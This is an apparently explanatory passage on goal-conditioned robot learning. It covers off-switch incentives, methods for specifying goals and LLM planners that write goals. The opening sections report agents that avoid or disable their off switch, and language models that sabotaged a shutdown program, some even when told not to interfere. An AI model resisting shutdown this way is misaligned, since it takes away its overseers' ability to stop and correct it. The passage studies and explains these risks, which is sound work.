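The pushing robot's case differs slightly because its goal is a set of states, which includes any state where the block is at its mark, whether the arm is on or off. If the robot is switched off before the block gets there, it fails, so until then it has a reason to avoid the switch. Afterwards it has no such reason, unless it expects someone to move the block again.

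What the robot learns then depends on how the program scores an interrupted attempt. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to reach the goal, but someone might switch it off after five. It can prevent this by first taking three steps to block the switch. An attempt lasts 50 steps, and each step earns the usual reward of −1 or 0. Reaching the goal without interruption earns a total of −9, or −12 if the robot blocks the switch first.

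| What the program does when the robot is off | Total for an interrupted attempt | What earns the most reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the attempt run to its time limit | −50 | Blocking the switch, if the chance of interruption is above 7% |
| Ends the attempt with no further penalties | −5 | Being switched off as early as possible |
| Deletes the attempt from memory | Not counted | Ignoring the switch |

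With the second rule, the robot would press its own off switch if it could, since every step it avoids saves a point. The last rule is close to what a designer would want. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to stop a learner from either avoiding or seeking interruptions. They proved that Q-learning needs no changes to meet this goal under their assumptions, because an off-policy learner can estimate the value of its actions as if no further interruptions would occur. The result covers interruptions that temporarily override the robot's actions, and it doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the right values.

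Penalising side effects doesn't necessarily stop an agent from disabling its off switch. In a grid world from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020), an agent with a relative reachability penalty disabled its switch, which incurred no penalty because it made no state harder to reach. An agent trained with attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, because that method penalises an agent for becoming more able to earn other rewards, as well as less able.

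Turner and colleagues' theorems about optimal policies may have little bearing on trained robots, which are often far from optimal. A policy that can't arrange four cubes is unlikely to work out that a switch threatens its plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that similar results hold for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing some setting, such as the goal, would redirect them to different outcomes to a sufficient degree. Goal-conditioned policies are designed to be redirected by changing the goal, but only within their goal space. A policy that moves a block to different marks may react to the switch in the same way whatever the mark.

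Another objection is that people don't pick goals at random. Nine in ten is a share of all possible goals, and a robot's owner might use only a few of them. If 95% of the owner's requests end with the robot parked and switched off, avoiding the off state helps with at most 5%. A designer can also include being switched off on request in the definition of success. But this reasoning relies on people choosing their goals well. If they don't consider the switch at all, avoiding it can still help the robot reach their goals, even though none was chosen at random.

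If a robot is never switched off during training, none of the attempts in its memory end early, so its value network has no data from which to learn that a hand on the switch leads to failure. *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) argues that shutdown could still be a problem. It assumes that training gives an agent some goal consistent with its past rewards, and that the agent pursues this goal in new situations. Many goals fit the same training, and the paper proves that, under further simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it first has the choice. The result depends on the agent understanding what the switch does, which a network trained only to push blocks has no obvious way to learn.

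Such a robot could still accidentally keep someone from using the switch. If it has learned to steer around moving obstacles, it may steer around a person reaching for the switch.

Language models, by contrast, have read a great deal about computers being shut down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave several of them a series of simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown program so they could continue, in up to 97% of attempts, and some did so even when told not to interfere. These models received their tasks in words, and their training differs greatly from that of a goal-conditioned robot, so we can't assume a robot would resist shutdown at the same rates. But the results do refute the idea that only an optimal agent would avoid being switched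 off.

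## How does a designer pick the right goal, and what if they cannot?

Suppose a woman wants her robot to clear the table after dinner. To give it a goal state, she has to know how the table should look afterwards, including whether the half-full wine bottle stays. She also has to know that the robot can achieve this, which it can't if anything belongs on a shelf above its reach. She must decide which details matter, for example that the plates have to be in the dishwasher but the chairs can stand anywhere. Then she has to express all this in a form the robot accepts, such as coordinates or a photograph.

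The robot's designer has already made some of these decisions for her. If the achieved-goal mapping φ copies only the positions of the plates, she cannot include the wine bottle in a goal.

A goal-conditioned policy also outputs an action for any goal it receives, so the designer gets no warning when a goal is impossible. A very low value estimate could in principle reveal such a goal, but these estimates are least reliable for goals the robot has never reached.

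A designer can specify the goal with a photograph instead of coordinates, but she has to clear the table herself before she can take it. This is worth doing if the robot will clear the same table every evening, but not if the job comes up only once, because she will already have done it.

### The cost of too much detail

A photograph also includes everything in view. Suppose it shows six objects, and the robot gets each of them within tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others. The robot meets the whole goal 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. If the woman cares about only two of the objects, the robot meets a goal limited to those two 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time. Nearly two thirds of the failures on the six-object goal involve only objects she doesn't care about. To reach 90% with all six, the robot would have to place each one correctly 98.3% of the time.

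The extra detail is useful if the other four objects already stand where the photograph shows them. The robot then only has to leave them alone, and the goal protects them as it would a vase in the robot's path. A shorter goal wouldn't protect them, so the shortest goal isn't always best.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured the cost of excess detail on OGBench, where a goal for moving a cube includes the gripper's position and the arm's velocities, although the final test checks only the cube. Their method, goal-set hindsight relabelling (GS-HER), adds a query q, a list with a 1 for every number in the state that counts and a 0 for every number that doesn't. A state s′ meets the goal g if

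(1/n) · Σ qᵢ(s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where n is the number of 1s in the query. In training, the program picks a goal from the recordings, as ordinary relabelling does, and pairs it with a query, often a random one. This works because a robot that reaches a state has also reached every set of states that contains it. If a cube ends up on the left mark, facing the wall, the attempt succeeded for the goal "on the left mark", for the goal "facing the wall" and for both together.

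The researchers tested five learning methods on five tasks in which an arm moves cubes and other objects. The average success rate was 24.5% with complete states as goals, 55.0% with queries, and 60.6% when the researchers chose the relevant numbers before training and kept them fixed. In one successful attempt, after the cube had arrived, a network trained on complete states still estimated that the goal was about as far away as possible, because the rest of the state didn't match. In mazes where the state contains only the robot's position, there was nothing to leave out, and all three approaches scored about 47%.

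Queries did not always help. For a four-legged robot in a maze, one value-learning method fell from 82% to 54% with queries, perhaps because learning so many kinds of goal at once interfered with learning the one that mattered. The query approach also needs a state made of meaningful numbers, which a camera image isn't. The user still has to provide the query, and in the main tests the researchers supplied the correct one.

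### Goals as distributions and ranges

Some goals depend on how objects are arranged relative to each other. If a robot is packing a box, the right place for an item depends on where the box is, so no fixed coordinates will do, with or without a query. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, replaced the goal state with a probability distribution over states, which they fitted to between 30 and 50 examples of the finished task. The robot's reward is higher in states that are more likely under this distribution. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the reward is

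r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average of the examples. Σ is a table that records how much each number varies across the examples and which numbers vary together.

If the examples show a box at various points along a line, spread about 20 cm around the centre, and an item always within about 1 cm of the box, the reward becomes −½[(b/20)² + (i − b)²], where b and i are the positions of the box and the item, in centimetres from the centre.

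| Box at | Item at | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 |
| 20 cm | 20 cm | −0.5 |
| 0 cm | 5 cm | −12.5 |
| 20 cm | 0 cm | −200.5 |

The robot incurs a small penalty when the box is off-centre and a large one when the item is outside it, without anyone having to specify that the item belongs in the box.

Nasiriany and colleagues point out that a distribution can express any reward that depends only on the state, if each state's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward. A single bell-shaped distribution can't express all such rewards, so the kind of distribution the designer chooses limits what a user can ask for, as the choice of φ does. For a task with four acceptable places for an object, the researchers used a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions.

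In simulation, the method often did as well as a learner that received the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, which trained its success classifier on the same few examples. VICE often failed to learn at all, possibly because the original VICE experiments had used hundreds or thousands of examples.

The examples have to vary in the details that don't matter to the task. If the box stood in the same place in all 50, the fitted distribution would include that place as part of the goal, and the robot would receive as large a penalty for moving the box 20 cm as for leaving the item out.

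The system in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) compares the scene before and after a single demonstration, then asks the user which changes matter. In the paper's example, a person pours milk from a carton into a bowl. The carton now holds less, the bowl holds more, and somebody may have nudged the bowl. The user says that only the bowl's contents matter, accepts anything from 0.28 to 0.32 litres, and widens "this bowl" to "any liquid container". The system needed ten questions to establish this. That number can grow with the number of objects, properties per object and settings needed to describe a range.

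The resulting goal requires a liquid container that holds about 0.3 litres. It doesn't specify milk, so a jug of water would pass. So would the milk carton, if it had 0.3 litres left and the system's knowledge base classed it as a liquid container. The questions help the user express a decision about each detail, but the user still has to make every decision correctly.

### Pointing the robot in the right direction

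Even a well-chosen goal is of little use if the robot's attempts never come near it. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, asked people to help by looking at two states and choosing the one closer to the goal. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), repeats four steps:

1. People compare pairs of states that the robot has already reached, and a network learns from their answers to estimate f(s, g), the distance from state s to goal g.
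2. The program picks one of the reached states, with a probability proportional to exp(−α · f(s, g)).
3. The robot returns to that state and explores from there with random movements.
4. The program relabels the attempts in hindsight and trains the policy on them.

The number α sets how much the program relies on the estimates. If α is 1, a state at an estimated distance of 2 is about 20 times (e³) as likely to be picked as one at an estimated distance of 5. The more distant state can still be picked, so a wrong answer delays the robot but doesn't rule out a route.

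When a reward is learned from people's comparisons, as it was for the simulated backflip, a mistaken answer changes the policy's objective. In HuGE, the answers affect only where the robot explores, so the researchers could use occasional, unreliable answers from more than a hundred untrained people over the internet. The method learned multi-stage tasks in simulation and also worked on physical robots.

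Torne and colleagues argue that bad answers can at worst slow the robot's learning, because the policy learns only from what the robot did. But HuGE still has the faults of relabelling. Like GCSL, it trains its policy by imitating relabelled attempts, so it can learn to repeat actions that reached a goal only by luck.

HuGE also needs a goal from the start, since nobody can judge which of two states is closer to an unknown goal. It suits a designer who can recognise progress but can't write a formula for it.

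### Working out the goal from what a person does

Someone who can't describe a goal may still be able to start working towards it while a robot watches. The robot can then infer the goal by inverse reinforcement learning, much as Shah and colleagues' robot inferred people's wishes from the state of a room. The robot must also use the inferred goal correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that adopts the person's reward as its own and learns to drink coffee instead of making it for the person.

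*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by modelling the situation as a two-player game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. If she wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when she gets some. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to make her wishes clear.

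A woman is cooking either a sauce that needs only tomatoes or a soup that needs tomatoes and onions, and the robot considers both equally likely. She picks up a tomato. If the robot assumes she is acting as she would alone, then she would always start with a tomato for the sauce but only half of the time for the soup, so the probability that she is making the sauce is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If the robot assumes she is trying to be informative, it can be almost certain she is making the sauce, because she would have picked up an onion first for the soup.

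Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who works as efficiently as possible on her own is not always doing what is best for the human-robot pair. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the idea with people.

In that 2018 paper, participants had to prepare a recipe with a robot that didn't know which one they had in mind. They succeeded more often with a robot that expected helpful hints than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One participant said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she worked with.

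The cooperative robot learns more because it makes stronger assumptions, which can also mislead it. If the woman making soup picks up a tomato only because it is nearer, the cooperative robot becomes almost certain of the wrong dish, while the more cautious robot is only 67% sure of it.

### Staying uncertain about the objective

A robot with a single fixed goal has no reason to check whether the goal is right. In the cooperative game, the robot starts with a set of possible objectives and a probability for each, and it updates these probabilities as it watches. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) uses bell-shaped distributions in a similar way, for example when a robot is unsure where a person will hand over an object. Only one place is right, so the robot has to keep watching to find out which. The same curve has a different meaning in *DisCo RL*, where it covers results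 that are all acceptable, so the robot can settle for any likely one.

A robot that is unsure of the goal can also do better by asking. Suppose it is 70% sure that its owner wants a mug taken to the sink. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −5 because she was still drinking from the mug, and asking subtracts 0.2 because it interrupts her. Acting on the guess scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 on average, while asking first scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Asking remains the better choice until the robot is about 97% sure. By the same reasoning, the robot can treat her reaching for the off switch as evidence that its guess is wrong.

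With this approach, the designer no longer has to choose one goal but still has to choose the set of possible objectives. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) includes that set and the starting probabilities in its definition of the game. An objective missing from the set has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. If the set contains only "take the mug to the sink" and "leave it on the table", the robot will never conclude that she wants a refill.

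The game also assumes that the human knows her own objective. If she hasn't decided what to do about the wine bottle, her actions can't reveal her decision, and asking her may only make her realise that she has to decide.

### Asking which block

Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, let a robot ask such questions in ordinary words, but they tend to act when they should ask. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, a method that makes a planner check an instruction against the scene before acting. A vision-language model lists the objects in view, their properties and their relative positions. The planner then queries this list for the details it needs, one at a time, until it either has a single interpretation or asks a question.

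For example, a user tells the robot to move the block in the red bowl to the green bowl. The planner looks up red bowls and finds two. It looks up their contents, finds a yellow block and a blue block, and asks which block the user means.

Rana and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials, 100 for each of three kinds of ambiguity and 100 with clear instructions. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better of the two language models they used.

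| Situation | Ambiguity detected | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is vague, such as "place something over the green bowl" | 99% | 98% |
| The object isn't there | 96% | 86% |
| Several objects match | 77% | 51% |
| All trials, including clear instructions | 80% | 78% |

The planner did worst when several objects matched the request. Rana and colleagues explain that if there are two red blocks, picking up either one seems to satisfy the request, so the planner can proceed without detecting the ambiguity. An older method, Inner Monologue, completed 62% of these tasks.

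The overall detection rate is surprisingly low given the three rows above it. On clear instructions, a trial counted as correct only if the planner carried out the right actions. If the overall figure is a plain average of the four groups, the planner was correct in only about half of the clear trials. Needless questions could explain part of these failures, and too many of them make a robot tiresome to use.

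The method also processed about 17 times as much text per trial as Inner Monologue. A program answered the questions and always named the correct object, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when a person answers carelessly or doesn't know the answer.

All three kinds of ambiguity concern which object or place the user means. "Put the blue block in the green bowl" counts as clear, even if the bowl is full of soup, as long as there is only one blue block and one green bowl.

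### Models that write the goals

A language model can also turn an instruction into a goal. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *UniPlan*, built a system that does this for a robot moving around a large indoor space. It has a map with photographs of the tables, counters and other furniture, and it handles an instruction as follows:

1. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, uses short captions to pick the places on the map that matter for the task.
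2. The model looks at the photographs of those places and writes down the relevant objects, their present condition and a formal goal.
3. An ordinary program adds the robot's position, the routes between the places and any closed doors.
4. A planning program searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

The formal goal is similar to the formulas of the STRIPS planner, except that no person has to write it. When the researchers had the model write everything, including the routes and doors, success fell from about 85% to 31% in the settings with closed doors.

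Other systems use a model to choose one subgoal at a time, as π0.7 does with the pictures that its image model draws. *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (Chen, Fang and Liu, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, to write subgoals for a simulated arm. RoboMME is a set of 16 tasks that require memory. In one, containers cover some coloured cubes and then swap places, and the robot has to pick up the container that hides the blue cube. Astra uses stored images of earlier events to write a single instruction, which usually includes the object's position in the current image. A second network, π0.5, moves the arm. A third, much smaller than Astra, checks every 16 steps whether the arm has finished, so the system calls Astra only when it needs a new subgoal or a check.

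| | UniPlan | Astra on RoboMME |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | An instruction and a map with photographs | An instruction, plus rules and permitted wordings for each task |
| What the model writes | The whole goal and the objects' present condition | One subgoal at a time |
| Success | 83.75% of plans | 79.13% of attempts |
| Average cost per task | 2 model calls, about 21 seconds of model time | 3.63 Astra calls, 80.84 seconds in total |
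| What the test left out | Errors in carrying out the plan | Changes in the scene while Astra is working |

When correct subgoals replaced Astra's, an arm controlled by π0.5 succeeded in 84.08% of attempts. About three quarters of the system's failures might therefore remain even if every subgoal were right, although Chen and colleagues have not yet traced the causes. The system did worst at inserting a peg and at pressing a button just as a moving cube made a particular pass over its target, succeeding in 9 of 50 attempts at each.

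An earlier system with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its planner had scored only 11.56%. The newer system has a better model, but it also provides different inputs and decides differently when to ask for a new subgoal. Chen and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so the better model may not account for the whole improvement.

Chen and colleagues also did not measure the amount of text processed or the price. The system waited at least 20 seconds between calls to Astra, and these waits account for about 53 of the 81 seconds. The simulator paused the arm's clock while Astra worked. In early runs without this pause, the arm usually used up its 1,300 steps before Astra replied.

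### Who chose the goal?

In both systems, a person had already decided what the result should be. One UniPlan instruction is to wash an apple from the fridge, fold a cloth from the couch, and leave both on the table in office 612. The model has to find the apple and translate the request, but it doesn't have to decide where the apple should go. Misunderstood instructions caused failures in 2.03% of cases, compared with 7.49% for mistakes about the condition of objects. Misunderstandings would probably cause more failures with a request such as "get the office ready for visitors".

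Chen and colleagues wrote rules for Astra that settle many points an instruction leaves open. If a user asks the robot to pick up a cube "again" without giving a number, Astra should take this to mean once. "Left" means the robot's left, which is on the right of the image. If a demonstration shows someone hooking a cube with a peg, the robot must use the peg too, even if pushing the cube by hand would be easier. A designer who defines a goal space has to make the same kind of decision about what counts as success. Here the designer made these decisions in English, separately for each task.

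A model can also write a goal that is correct but incomplete. Another of UniPlan's instructions is to place the mango into the fridge. If the model writes only that the mango must be in the fridge, the planning program will leave the fridge door open, because closing it is an extra action with a cost. Ye and colleagues scored plans using a program with a goal test for each task. If the test doesn't check the door either, a plan that leaves it open counts as a success.

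Language models make it easier to choose a goal. They largely remove the work of expressing it, and their general knowledge can supply details that a user forgets to mention, such as that people normally close fridges. A direct test would use instructions that omit something most people care about, and count how often the model's goal includes it. Neither study did this, so the high success rates are evidence that models can translate a clear request and keep track of objects, but not that they can choose the right goal.

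### What an explicit goal still offers

A written goal is short enough to read before the robot moves. In UniPlan, the model writes the goal before the planning program starts, so a person could correct a wrong office number before then. A person can't check a reward network trained on human comparisons by reading it, because the preferences are spread over all its weights. A goal image is easy to look at, but it doesn't show which of its details the robot will treat as important.

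A user can also change an explicit goal without retraining the robot. Vélez García and colleagues gave one trained network different queries, and it could bring a cube to a spot on the table, bring it to a point in the air or move the gripper to a chosen place. It struggled when the query included both the cube's position and its rotation, so the robot can't necessarily reach every goal a user can state.

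A designer who rereads a goal can find mistakes in what it includes but will often miss what it leaves out. Few people who read "the mango is in the fridge" would think about whether the door is left open. They would be more likely to notice this in a list of everything the plan will change. A planner such as UniPlan's has the information for this list because it works out the effects of each action before the robot moves. The list would include "fridge: open", but it could not include a vase that the model had not recorded.
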